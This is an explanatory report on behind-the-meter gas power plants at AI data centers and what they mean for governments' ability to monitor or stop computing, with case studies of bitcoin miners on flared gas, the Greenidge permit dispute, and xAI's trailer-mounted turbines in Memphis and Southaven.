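# On-site and behind-the-meter power generation for AI data centers

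## How AI data centers are powered and why many are leaving the grid

An AI data center is one or more buildings filled with specialized chips that train and run AI models. The chips need a lot of electricity, and because they operate day and night, the supply must rarely fail. Until 2024, almost every developer bought that electricity from the local utility. Since then, many developers, especially in the United States, have begun building their own power plants beside their data centers. Most of these plants burn natural gas, and most exist because connecting to the public grid would have taken years.

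The move to on-site power also matters for AI governance. If a government or court wanted a company to stop its computing, the utility could open a breaker at a campus on the public grid, but it may have no breaker to open at a campus with its own plant. This depends on how the site is wired, which company announcements don't reliably show.

### From the power line to the chip

Electricity reaches a conventional campus over a transmission line, typically at 100,000 volts or more. In the campus substation, transformers lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts, and switchgear (banks of heavy breakers and switches) divides the power among the buildings. Transformers beside each hall lower the voltage again, to a few hundred volts. The current then passes through a battery system that can carry the load for a few minutes if the supply fails, long enough for backup generators to start.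 It then goes to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, where power supplies convert it from alternating to direct current and lower the voltage in stages to the roughly one volt that a chip runs on.

A private power plant replaces only the first part of that chain. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) warn that a campus can't use its generators until its transformers and switchgear arrive. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and data center industries.

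Power is the rate of energy use, and data center power is usually measured in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (thousands of megawatts). One gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 US homes, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe*, so one megawatt can supply about 750. A large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt. *The sprint* (2026), from RaboResearch, the research arm of the Dutch bank Rabobank, puts the capacity of data centers across the major US electricity markets at about 48 gigawatts in 2025. Developers now propose single campuses of several gigawatts. Electricity bills measure energy, which is power multiplied by time, so a one-megawatt load that runs for an hour uses one megawatt-hour.

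### Four ways to supply a campus

A meter sits where the customer's wires join the grid and measures the electricity that crosses. Equipment on the grid's side is "in front of the meter", and equipment on the customer's side is "behind the meter".

With *ordinary grid supply*, the data center buys power from the utility like any other customer and keeps generators only for emergencies. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is in this category despite its size, because the new gas plants that the utility Entergy is building to serve it will deliver their power over the public grid. With a *front-of-the-meter contract*, the data center's owner signs a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy the output of a named plant, but the plant still feeds the grid and the data center still draws from it. For example, Meta has a deal for 2.1 GW from nuclear plants that the power company Vistra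 already runs.

In *co-location*, a power plant connected to the grid also supplies a data center through a direct wire. Texas regulators approved one such pairing in May 2026, between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. In *island operation*, the site runs on its own generation without using a connection to the public grid. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a site in Sterling, Virginia, that Vantage Data Centers has run this way since September 2025, on eight gas turbines. The phrase "behind the meter" covers both arrangements, which causes much confusion.

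Some sites combine these arrangements. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of on-site generators and permission to import only 250 MW from the grid. It could in principle keep running through a grid outage, but if its own plant failed, it would have to find other power for 750 MW of load or shed it. Off-grid operation is often a phase that lasts a few years. Amazon plans to start its GW Ranch campus in West Texas, with a 7.65 GW gas plant, entirely off the Texas grid and move it to grid service later, Thomas (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Most companies that promote off-grid data centers admit that they eventually want a grid connection, according to Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*.

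A press release that describes a nuclear plant as "powering" a campus often refers only to a front-of-the-meter contract. Meta, for example, has announced nuclear deals for its Prometheus campus in Ohio with Vistra and two reactor developers, Oklo and TerraPower. But according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey from the market intelligence firm Cleanview, the generation under construction for the campus is 400 MW of gas turbines and engines with no grid connection. Analysts also misclassify plants sometimes. RaboResearch lists the Hyperion plants as behind the meter, but Holbrook and colleagues found that Entergy was shipping the gas and classed the campus as utility-served. Their evidence is stronger. The difference is large for anyone concerned with control, because under a purchase agreement the utility can still cut the campus off, whatever plant the contract names.

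### Why developers stopped waiting

A developer who asks for a grid connection must wait while planners study what new transmission lines or larger transformers the load would require, and then wait for them to be built. RaboResearch estimates that the whole process takes 36 to 84 months, while building the data center takes 12 to 24 months. Thomas found waits of up to seven years in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers. AEP Ohio, the utility for much of central Ohio, told its regional grid operator in late 2025 that it could not reliably serve any of 13 GW of new data center load before the last quarter of 2031. The queue of large customers in Texas grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025.

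These waits delay the income from an AI data center, which Thomas estimates at $10–12 million per megawatt a year. Microsoft's September 2025 contract with the cloud company Nebius supports that estimate. Microsoft agreed to pay $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt a year.

At Thomas's rate, a 500 MW campus would earn $5–6 billion a year. If it could open now on its own generators or in two years on the grid, waiting for the grid would put $10–12 billion of revenue at risk. Private power usually costs more per unit. RaboResearch estimates $100–165 per megawatt-hour for gas generation behind the meter, including the cost of the plant, against $90–95 from the grid. A 500 MW campus running at full load uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year, so the premium would be between $22 million and $330 million annually. Even at the top of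 that range, ten years of private power would cost only $3.3 billion more than grid power.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of private power, because revenue is not profit and a developer who expects to wait can also delay buying the chips, which are the larger expense. But private power would still come out ahead if the gain were much smaller, and the gain may be much larger for a company that sells its own AI models. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of computing can bring a model developer as much as $100 billion a year in revenue from its models, while the power plant costs roughly $5 billion to build. At that rate, revenue would match the cost of the plant in about 20 days.

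Reliability is a weakness of off-grid power. Operators of large data centers normally expect power 99.99 percent of the time, which allows less than an hour of outage a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen island projects plan for 99 or 99.9 percent, and 99 percent means more than three and a half days a year without power. A training run can tolerate outages better than a service with paying users, because the operator saves the model's state at intervals and resumes from the last save. Critics doubt that the plants will meet even these lower targets. In July 2026 an off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and fell back on diesel generators, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). In the same article, the energy investor Jigar Shah calls the whole approach "a flimsy way to deploy AI." His objection concerns how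 many such campuses will succeed, but orders have continued despite it.

On-site plants can be built faster partly because they need fewer approvals. Developers can obtain permits for them and build them without approval from the utility or the grid operator responsible for reliability (Day and Chediak, 2026, *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*). Ohio went further in 2025 by creating a 45-day approval track for behind-the-meter generation that requires no public notice or hearing. Thomas suspects that some developers in Texas also want to avoid interruptions, because a 2025 law allows the grid operator to disconnect very large customers when the grid is under stress.

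### What they are installing

Heavy-duty gas turbines produce roughly 400 MW each and are the most efficient option when their exhaust heat also drives a steam turbine (a "combined-cycle" plant), but buyers wait three to seven years for them. Aeroderivative turbines are smaller gas turbines based on aircraft engine designs. They typically produce 30 to 50 MW, and some arrive on trailers. Reciprocating engines burn gas to drive pistons, as a truck engine does, and produce about 0.5 to 20 MW each, so a big campus may need hundreds. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, which cuts local air pollution and makes permits easier to get. Solar farms need no fuel but take up a lot of land, and new small reactors will contribute little before the early 2030s. Batteries absorb the sudden swings in an AI training load, which are too quick for an engine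 or turbine to follow.

Large turbines are scarce, so buyers have turned to smaller generators. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) found that planned engine capacity for data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW. Smaller generators also require less spare capacity, because when one of twenty engines fails, the others can take over its load, while a site with a single turbine would lose all its power. Engineers call having one more generator than the load requires "N+1 redundancy." *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy data firm Enverus that a site with engines or fuel cells needs as little as 1.1 times its load in generating capacity, compared with about 1.5 times for large turbines. A campus that needs 500 MW of *firm output* (the power a plant can be relied on to deliver)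 would therefore need as little as 550 MW of *nameplate capacity* (the most its generators can produce) with engines or fuel cells, or about 750 MW with large turbines.

### How much they have announced

Published totals for private data center power differ by a factor of almost eighteen. The largest US figure comes from Martos of Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that catalogs power plants. In November, EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reported the latest worldwide count, from the energy research firm BloombergNEF. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* (Thomas, 2026) reported that Cleanview's total passed 100 GW in October.

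| Tracker and source | Date (2026) | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Energy Monitor (Martos) | August | US gas plants of 50 MW or more, not yet running, that mainly serve data centers, behind the meter or "dedicated" | 189 GW |
| BloombergNEF (EconoTimes) | November | Announced gas plants alongside data centers | 181 GW worldwide, of which 165 GW in the US |
| Cleanview (Thomas) | October | US gas plants behind the meter at data centers, at every stage | over 100 GW |
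| SemiAnalysis (Holbrook and colleagues) | September | Binding equipment orders for AI computing behind the meter | 75 GW |
| Enverus (Haubert) | August | Forecast of US data center demand served behind the meter, 2026–2030 | 22.5 GW |
| Occam Edge (Axios) | July | Projects with on-site power as the main supply | 10.6 GW |

The estimates disagree partly because they were made at different times, but more because they use different definitions. BloombergNEF's worldwide count stood at 114 GW in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Global Energy Monitor's "dedicated" plants may deliver their power over the grid, so its total includes generation in front of the meter. Enverus measures the load that private plants will serve, which is smaller than the generators' nameplate capacity. The meaning of "under construction" also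 varies. In mid-2026 Thomas found 1.1 GW of private generation under construction when he counted power equipment, and about 7.8 GW due in 2027 when he counted every project where work on the data center had begun.

Announcements and even permits are weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas received its air authorization in 26 days for a $900 fee. The developer Fermi America describes its Project Matador, near Amarillo, as under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable building work for months. The project has no tenant and cannot raise the money without one. Equipment orders are stronger evidence because buyers put down deposits, though Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that speculators have also ordered turbines without having a site for them.

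History suggests that most proposed gas plants will never operate. Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?* found that 31 percent of the gas plants US developers proposed between 2000 and 2023 reached commercial operation. Thomas told Axios that he expects only 20 to 25 percent of the current national pipeline to operate, because so many proposals depend on uncertain data centers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that plans for private gas plants at US data centers had passed 115 GW by October 2026, with 4.9 GW operating. Applying Thomas's rate to those plans gives 23–29 GW. S&P Global Energy, working from permits, fuel contracts and firm orders, expects a similar 22–32 GW of on-site generation by 2030. SemiAnalysis projects much more, 40 GW by 2028.

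The historical rate is an imperfect guide because most of those older plants were meant to sell power to the grid. A private plant avoids the wait to connect to the grid but usually depends on a single customer. It still seems reasonable to expect a few tens of gigawatts of private capacity by 2030, which would be enough to move a substantial part of new AI computing onto private power.

### Seeing, slowing and stopping

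Leverage here means the ability of people other than a data center's operator to see, slow or stop its computing. They can have one of these abilities without the others, and private power affects each differently.

A utility routinely knows which data center campuses it serves, how much power each can use and whether each is running. When a campus is off the grid, outsiders have to piece this information together from air permits, company filings and satellite images. Thomas found one of the country's largest operating private power plants, at the Novva data center in West Jordan, Utah, although it had started up with almost no press coverage.

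The queue for grid connections has slowed AI for years by delaying data center campuses or limiting their size, though nobody designed it for that purpose. Developers who build their own power plants avoid the queue, but they still need air permits, gas pipelines and machinery, any of which can hold up a project.

Stopping a data center means cutting off computing that is already under way and keeping it off. The authority to disconnect a data center from its power plant is not always enough to do this. Under the Freestone County approval, the Texas grid operator can order the power plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes, and the data center must then reduce its consumption or switch to backup. If it has enough backup generation, its chips can keep running without the plant. All three tests therefore apply to each of the cases that follow.

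## Bitcoin mining on flared and stranded gas

Bitcoin miners were running computers on private gas generators years before AI developers tried it. Mining sites are much smaller than AI campuses and their machines do simpler work, but several governments have since tried to slow or stop mining. Together they have used most of the methods a state might use to shut down computing, including computing with its own power plant.

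### From waste gas to computation

Oil wells usually bring up natural gas along with the oil. If there is no nearby pipeline to carry the gas to buyers, or the pipeline is full, the operator often burns the gas at the top of a stack. This is called *flaring*, and it wastes the gas's energy. *Stranded gas* is a broader term for gas that nobody can bring to a buyer at a profit.

Bitcoin mining can use this gas because it turns electricity into income almost anywhere. Mining machines make trillions of guesses a second at a number that satisfies a rule in the Bitcoin software. The first miner to find one adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's shared ledger and receives new bitcoin. Location doesn't affect the odds of a guess succeeding, so the miner puts a generator beside the well, pipes in the gas, and runs a cable to a container full of mining machines. A satellite or cellular link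 connects the machines to the rest of the network.

Crusoe, founded in 2018, built its first business this way. By March 2025 it had deployed more than 425 of these containers, with over 250 MW of capacity, according to Crusoe (2025). The containers averaged about 0.6 MW each and were in Colorado, North Dakota, Montana, Wyoming, New Mexico, Utah, Texas and Argentina. Crusoe then agreed to sell the whole mining operation, with about 135 employees, to the bitcoin and power company NYDIG. It kept a major stake in the combined business, according to CNBC's *Crusoe Energy sells bitcoin mining unit*, and turned to building AI data centers, including the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. By June 2026 its contracted AI capacity was approaching 5 GW, about twenty times the capacity of the flare-gas fleet.

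### How much gas a megawatt takes

At its Hulk site in Williams County, North Dakota, NYDIG buys gas that the neighboring oil producer would otherwise flare, according to the company's application to the state, *Air Permit to Construct* (2026). The North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality's draft *Air Pollution Control Permit to Construct* (June 2026) rates the site's main generator, a single gas turbine, at 13.3 MW and its fuel use at 134.6 million British thermal units (Btu) an hour.

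A megawatt-hour is 3.412 million Btu, so the turbine takes in 39.4 MW of fuel and turns about 34 percent of it into electricity. Ordinary pipeline gas holds roughly 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, so the turbine would burn about 130,000 cubic feet an hour, or 3.1 million cubic feet a day. As a rule of thumb, a million cubic feet of gas a day supports a little over 4 MW of electric output. Gas straight from an oil well usually holds more energy than pipeline gas, so the real volume at Hulk is probably lower.

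At the same efficiency, a 1 GW AI campus would burn about 234 million cubic feet of gas a day. Crusoe estimates that its flare-gas business kept nearly 22 billion cubic feet from being flared in its first seven years. The campus would burn that much in three or four months. More efficient turbines would use less gas, but a campus of this size would still need a pipeline, because no single group of flares could supply it.

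### Why the model suited mining better than AI

Mining sites are small and easy to move, which matters because gas output from a new oil well declines quickly. At NYDIG's Davidsen Atlas site near Fairview, Montana, eight engines power a data center of about 14.9 MW. According to the Montana Department of Environmental Quality's *Environmental Assessment* (2026), construction was expected to take about 30 days and normal operation to require nobody on site. When the gas runs low, the owner can truck the equipment to another well, which isn't possible with an AI campus.

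Miners also tolerate interruptions. Each guess is independent of the last, so an outage costs a miner only the income from the time the machines are off. At Greenidge, a gas plant in upstate New York that powers bitcoin machines on-site, a customer's machines were switched off whenever mining was unprofitable, and the plant sold the spare electricity (Greenidge, 2026). AI chips earn too much to be switched off this readily, since each day of downtime costs about $30,000 per megawatt at Thomas's estimate of their income. Training a large model also requires thousands of chips to work in step, so a power failure in one hall can stall the others.

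The third difference is bandwidth. A mining machine receives a short description of the next batch of transactions and occasionally sends back a result, which a slow connection can handle. Chips that train a frontier model exchange huge amounts of data, so developers put them on one campus or connect a few campuses with high-capacity fiber. A container at a well could still run a smaller model for paying users if it had a good enough connection.

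These differences mostly make frontier AI easier for a government to control than bitcoin mining, because a large AI campus is hard to hide and very slow to move. A government that failed to stop its bitcoin miners might therefore still be able to stop an AI campus.

### Cutting miners off through the grid

Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, requires cryptocurrency miners to accept interruptions as a condition of service. Its tariff for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains" covers businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of mining capacity. On two hours' notice, the utility can require them to cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak, so a 20 MW mine would have to drop to 1 MW. It can do this for up to 300 hours a year, or about 3.4 percent of the time. The tariff was written to protect the grid, and it curtails mining only for short periods. It also gives miners a reason to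 hide what they do, so Hydro-Québec can apply different connection charges if it discovers within five years that a customer who requested power for another purpose is mining.

Kazakhstan went further in January 2022, when the national grid operator, KEGOC, cut off registered miners entirely for the last week of the month. The country was short of electricity, and many miners had moved there from China. The registered miners were easy to disconnect because the government knew where they were. But the energy ministry had estimated a few months earlier that unregistered miners used about twice as much power as registered ones, and KEGOC could not disconnect them selectively until someone had found them. Investigators closed more than 100 illegal mining sites over the following weeks.

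China tried to end mining altogether. The central government called for a crackdown in May 2021, and provinces began closing mines within weeks. In June, Sichuan told its power companies to stop supplying 26 suspected mining projects. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, estimated China's share of world mining from the internet addresses of miners in participating *mining pools*, groups that combine their guesses and share the rewards. The share fell from about 46 percent in April 2021 to zero in July and August, then rose to 22 percent in September and was 21 percent in January 2022.

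Miners could hardly have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many had never stopped and had temporarily hidden behind foreign proxy servers, which disguise a machine's location. The figures are rough, since proxies can also make a foreign miner look Chinese. But Bitcoin mining used more than 10 GW worldwide at the time, so a 21 percent share would mean that miners in China were using over 2 GW despite the ban. Some miners spread their machines over many sites to avoid attention, and some bought electricity directly from small hydropower dams that were not connected to the main grid. An order to the grid company could not cut off power from those dams, so local officials had to find the machines themselves.

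### When the miner has its own plant

If a mining site has no grid connection, the state often regulates it mainly through the air permit for its generators. In 2026, residents of Richland County, Montana, asked the state to refuse a permit for NYDIG's Davidsen Atlas site. The Montana Department of Environmental Quality replied in *Montana Air Quality Permit #5357-00* (2026) that it was "obligated" to issue the permit because NYDIG had shown that its engines would meet air quality standards. The department had already issued 14 permits for similar NYDIG sites. The permit became final in July, less than three months after the application was complete.

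The permit gives the site's coordinates, limits the number of engines, requires annual production reports and lets inspectors in at reasonable times. Montana can revoke it if NYDIG breaks its conditions, which concern engines, emissions and dust. The permit therefore gives the state grounds to close the site for polluting too much, but not for what its computers are used for.

New York's climate law gave its regulators more room, and they used it against Greenidge. The plant, on Seneca Lake, had burned coal until 2011. It reopened in 2017 as a 107 MW gas plant, after its owner had told the state that it would sell limited amounts of electricity to the grid. In 2019 it began mining bitcoin. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024) includes the company's own figures for where the electricity went:

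| Period | To the grid | To the miners |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61,232 MWh | 7,812 MWh |
| 2020 | 215,588 MWh | 132,215 MWh |
| January–June 2021 | 76,486 MWh | 112,474 MWh |

The plant's air permit expired in September 2021, but New York law keeps an old permit in force while the state considers a timely renewal application and during any appeal within the agency. The department refused the renewal in June 2022 because the plant's emissions conflicted with the state's climate targets. Greenidge said it could "continue running uninterrupted" while it challenged the decision (Rochester Beacon's *DEC denies Greenidge permit renewal application*, 2022).

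The appeal within the department lasted until May 2024, when a regional director upheld the refusal. Greenidge then sued. Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* records that a court annulled the refusal that November. The court agreed that the department could refuse a permit on climate grounds, but found that it should also have considered whether the plant was justified despite the conflict. The two sides settled in November 2025. Greenidge announced that it would cut its permitted emissions by 44 percent by 2030, which meant a 25 percent cut from its actual emissions. In August 2026, almost five years after the old permit expired, the company was still operating while it waited for the final version of the new one.

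A 2023 ruling in the case could matter for AI. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes within the department, found that the purpose of the electricity was irrelevant to whether the plant's emissions fit the climate targets. But the judge also found that the department could consider that purpose when deciding whether the plant was justified even if its emissions did not fit. On that reading, a regulator with a similar law could consider what a private plant's computers are used for, although it would still have to defend its decision in court.

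Bitcoin's economics did more than the state to stop the mining. *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* (Mantius, 2026) reports that mining a bitcoin cost Greenidge 171.5 percent of the coin's value in the first half of 2026, up from 71.4 percent a year earlier. Over the same period, sales to the grid rose from 37 to 82 percent of the company's revenue, according to Greenidge. In December the company agreed to remove 17,090 mining machines belonging to an affiliate of NYDIG by the end of January 2027 (Basis Desk, *Greenidge Settles Mining Hosting Arbitration for $2.8M*, 2026).

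The company, now called Vulcan Infrastructure and Power, wants to turn the site into an AI data center. A statewide pause on permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, which Governor Kathy Hochul ordered in July 2026, may delay the plan. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that state officials would not say whether the pause covered the site. The plan also depends on the public grid. Mantius found that the company had requested 260 MW from the grid, more than twice what its own plant can produce, and had approval for 60 MW. If it gets the rest, the grid operator will be able to cut off most of the site's power, which it could never do when the plant was running its own miners.

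## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, pioneered the use of trailer-mounted gas generators for frontier AI at a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. It then built a much larger turbine plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Unlike Greenidge, which had an air permit and fought to keep it, xAI started its turbines and later argued about whether they needed one.

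### From 35 turbines to 69

Work on the first Memphis site, Colossus 1, began in May 2024 in a former oven factory. Gas generators arrived in June, and Thomas found that the first chips had power by early September. Many neighbors and elected officials learned of the project only when xAI announced it that June, according to The Atlantic's *Inside the Dirty, Dystopian World of AI Data Centers* (2026). Aerial images later showed as many as 35 turbines. During 2025 the site was connected to the public grid, and xAI cut back its turbines. The company obtained a permit for 15 and was reportedly running 12.

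Colossus 2, a second Memphis data center, needed far more power. Its turbines stand about a mile away in Southaven, on a site that xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought in July 2025. A year later the state compiled a list of every trailer-mounted turbine there, with its capacity and its arrival and retirement dates, and attached it to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026). Adding up the entries gives the size of the fleet over time:

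| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Nameplate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | 405 MW |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 576 MW |
| April 14, 2026 | 37 | 876 MW |
| May 13, 2026 | 58 | 1,461 MW |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1,776 MW |
| End of August 2026 (scheduled) | 58 | 1,486 MW |
| January 1, 2027 (scheduled) | 42 | 1,200 MW |
| July 15, 2027 (scheduled) | 0 | 0 MW |

Outsiders could tell roughly how big the plant was, but the exact number had to come from the company. Thomas put the operating capacity of both sites together at 1,498 MW in mid-2026. That is barely more than the state's figure for Southaven alone on May 13, the date of his satellite images, so he probably missed some turbines or rated them lower. Lawyers for the NAACP, the civil rights organization that sued xAI, counted 33 turbines in a photograph taken on April 14, but the state's list has 37 for that date.

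SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI and has renamed it SpaceXAI. According to Electrek, it also sells computing from the Memphis data centers to Anthropic and Google. An order against the turbines could therefore affect three frontier AI developers.

### How the turbines ran without a permit

The federal Clean Air Act leaves most permitting to the states. Each state writes a plan for meeting federal air standards, and once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit from a state permit board before anyone builds a new stationary source of pollution. In Memphis, the county health department issues these permits.

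A large source must also meet stricter federal requirements, which the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out. The operator must show with computer models that the plant won't push the region's air past federal limits. It must also cut emissions as much as regulators consider feasible at a reasonable cost, and monitor the air. All of this must be settled before construction starts.

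xAI avoided the process by leaving its turbines on trailers. On July 25, 2025, it told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to bring in temporary turbines. The department answered four days later with a two-paragraph letter. It treated the turbines as "mobile sources", which need no permit, as long as each one stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. The first three arrived on August 1. xAI had made a similar argument in Memphis, where it said that its turbines needed no permit because they would run for less than a year.

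Federal law has a similar allowance for portable "nonroad" engines, so a contractor who tows a diesel generator between building sites doesn't need a new permit for each one. But the Southaven trailers each hold 16 to 30 MW of generating capacity and stay parked while the turbines run. The turbines therefore fit the federal definition of a stationary turbine, which DeSoto County News reports as one "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function."

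The twelve-month limit was also weaker than it sounds, because the department applied it to each turbine rather than to the whole plant. xAI could therefore run the site for almost two years, from August 2025 to July 2027, while most of the turbines stayed for a year or less.

MZX Tech applied on August 22, 2025, for a permit to build 41 permanent turbines on the same site, and the permit board approved the plant on March 11, 2026. By then, 27 temporary turbines already stood on the property. The permanent plant would produce roughly 1.2 GW, according to Particle.news' *Mississippi Regulators Approve xAI's 41-Turbine Gas Plant for Southaven Data Hubs*. Local groups and the NAACP challenged the new permit in April, as their lawyers announced in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026).

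### Regulators and judges disagree

On January 15, 2026, the EPA finalized new standards for stationary turbines and noted that a stationary turbine may be mounted on a trailer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig observed in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that this appears to contradict what the government later argued in court. xAI brought in most of the turbines, another 42, after the EPA's announcement.

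Mississippi's regulators kept their interpretation of the state's permitting rules, and in the agreed order of July 30, 2026, they and MZX Tech declared that the turbines had not violated those rules. The company paid no fine under the order. It promised to retire each turbine by a fixed date, report on its progress every two weeks, and test the emissions of the 14 smallest units. It also promised to bring in no more turbines after July 15, the day the last two arrived.

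The order let 13 turbines stay beyond twelve months because construction of the permanent plant was running late. Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reports that three of them got an extra five months. If the company breaks the conditions for a turbine, that turbine loses its exemption and needs a permit.

The serious challenge came under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. The NAACP gave notice in February 2026 that it intended to sue, and filed the case in federal court in Mississippi in April. Two environmental law groups, the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice, represent it. The NAACP claims that xAI needed permits both to build the plant and to operate it as a major source of pollution. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose daily penalties. In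 May it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would shut the turbines down while the case continued.

In June the US Department of Justice asked to join the lawsuit so it could seek to have the case dismissed. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin backed the request. The government argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch control over enforcing federal law. It relied partly on a 2023 Supreme Court case about the government's power to end certain whistleblower suits. The NAACP replied that those whistleblowers sue under a different kind of statute, which lets them act on the government's behalf.

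In October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the NAACP's suit against xAI but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30 she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She reasoned that people who bring citizen suits sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so they don't take over the government's role. She also held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

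That ruling badly weakens xAI's main defense, but it doesn't decide whether the company broke the law. The turbines can still run. The court had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24, but in mid-October xAI described the hearing as still to come. In late November, Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* listed no decision on the injunction.

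The government is also still trying to stop the suit. On October 23 it asked Judge Brown to declare that the suit cannot continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). If the courts eventually accept that argument, residents will be able to bring such a suit only when the administration in power allows it.

### The evidence of harm

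Most of the pollution figures in the case are for *potential* emissions, which engineers calculate from a turbine's specifications rather than measure at the stack. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in its most recent reporting year. The estimate rose to 2,508 tons with 33 turbines. The alleged total had passed 5,000 tons by the October ruling, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

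The 41 permanent turbines, which must have stronger controls, would emit almost 425 tons. Per megawatt of capacity, that is about an eighth of the estimate for the first 27 temporary turbines. The difference gives some idea of how much the permit process helped the neighbors, though both figures are calculated rather than measured.

Most air measurements come from around Colossus 1, and their results are mixed. In June 2025 an analysis for the city of Memphis found "no dangerous levels" of pollutants at three locations, but the Southern Environmental Law Center criticized its methods. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen substantially since xAI announced the project. But satellites measure the gas through the whole depth of the atmosphere, and the data center is surrounded by other heavy industry, so the data can't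 show how much of the nitrogen dioxide people breathed came from the turbines.

Residents near Colossus 1 say their breathing problems have flared up since xAI arrived. In Southaven, some NAACP members who live less than a mile from the stacks say they have lost sleep and changed their routines. In June 2026, other residents filed a proposed class action over the noise, saying it had kept them awake and lowered their home values. In July, xAI and SpaceX asked the court to dismiss several of those claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

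xAI set out its side in an October filing to the federal appeals court, which Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) describes. The company points to the state's written approval and says that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It says that monitoring and expert modeling show no violations from the turbines, and that it has already removed nearly a dozen of them. The NAACP notes that the American Lung Association gave both counties an "F" for ozone in 2026. Both statements can be true, because the association grades counties by its own test. An area can also meet the federal standards while extra pollution still raises the risk to people with asthma or heart disease.

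The company also argued that its computing was too important to interrupt. It told the court that under an injunction "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function" and the companies would lose billions of dollars. It added that the US military relies on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict. The company has reason to exaggerate the damage, but if the claim is roughly right, xAI has no ready substitute for its turbines, and a judge could stop much of its computing by closing one power plant. That dependence also makes a judge less likely to order a closure, since more customers would lose service.

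### A missing permit in New Jersey

In Vineland, New Jersey, the lack of an air permit delayed the power plant itself. The cloud company Nebius planned to run 400 MW of gas engines there to power the computing that Microsoft had ordered for $17.4 billion. Thomas reported that in mid-2026 Nebius was still struggling to get its permit and faced opposition from residents. It was due to deliver the computing in nine stages, seven of which depended on the gas plant starting that year. If the stages are equal in size, the missing permit put about $2.7 billion of annual revenue at risk.

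Nebius may have changed its equipment in response. In May 2026 it signed a contract with Bloom Energy, a fuel-cell manufacturer, for 328 MW at an undisclosed US site, which Thomas thinks is probably Vineland. Bloom's fuel cells emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide than gas turbines. If Thomas is right, the permit requirement delayed the computing but also led to a cleaner plant before neighbors were exposed to the exhaust.

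### What permit law achieved

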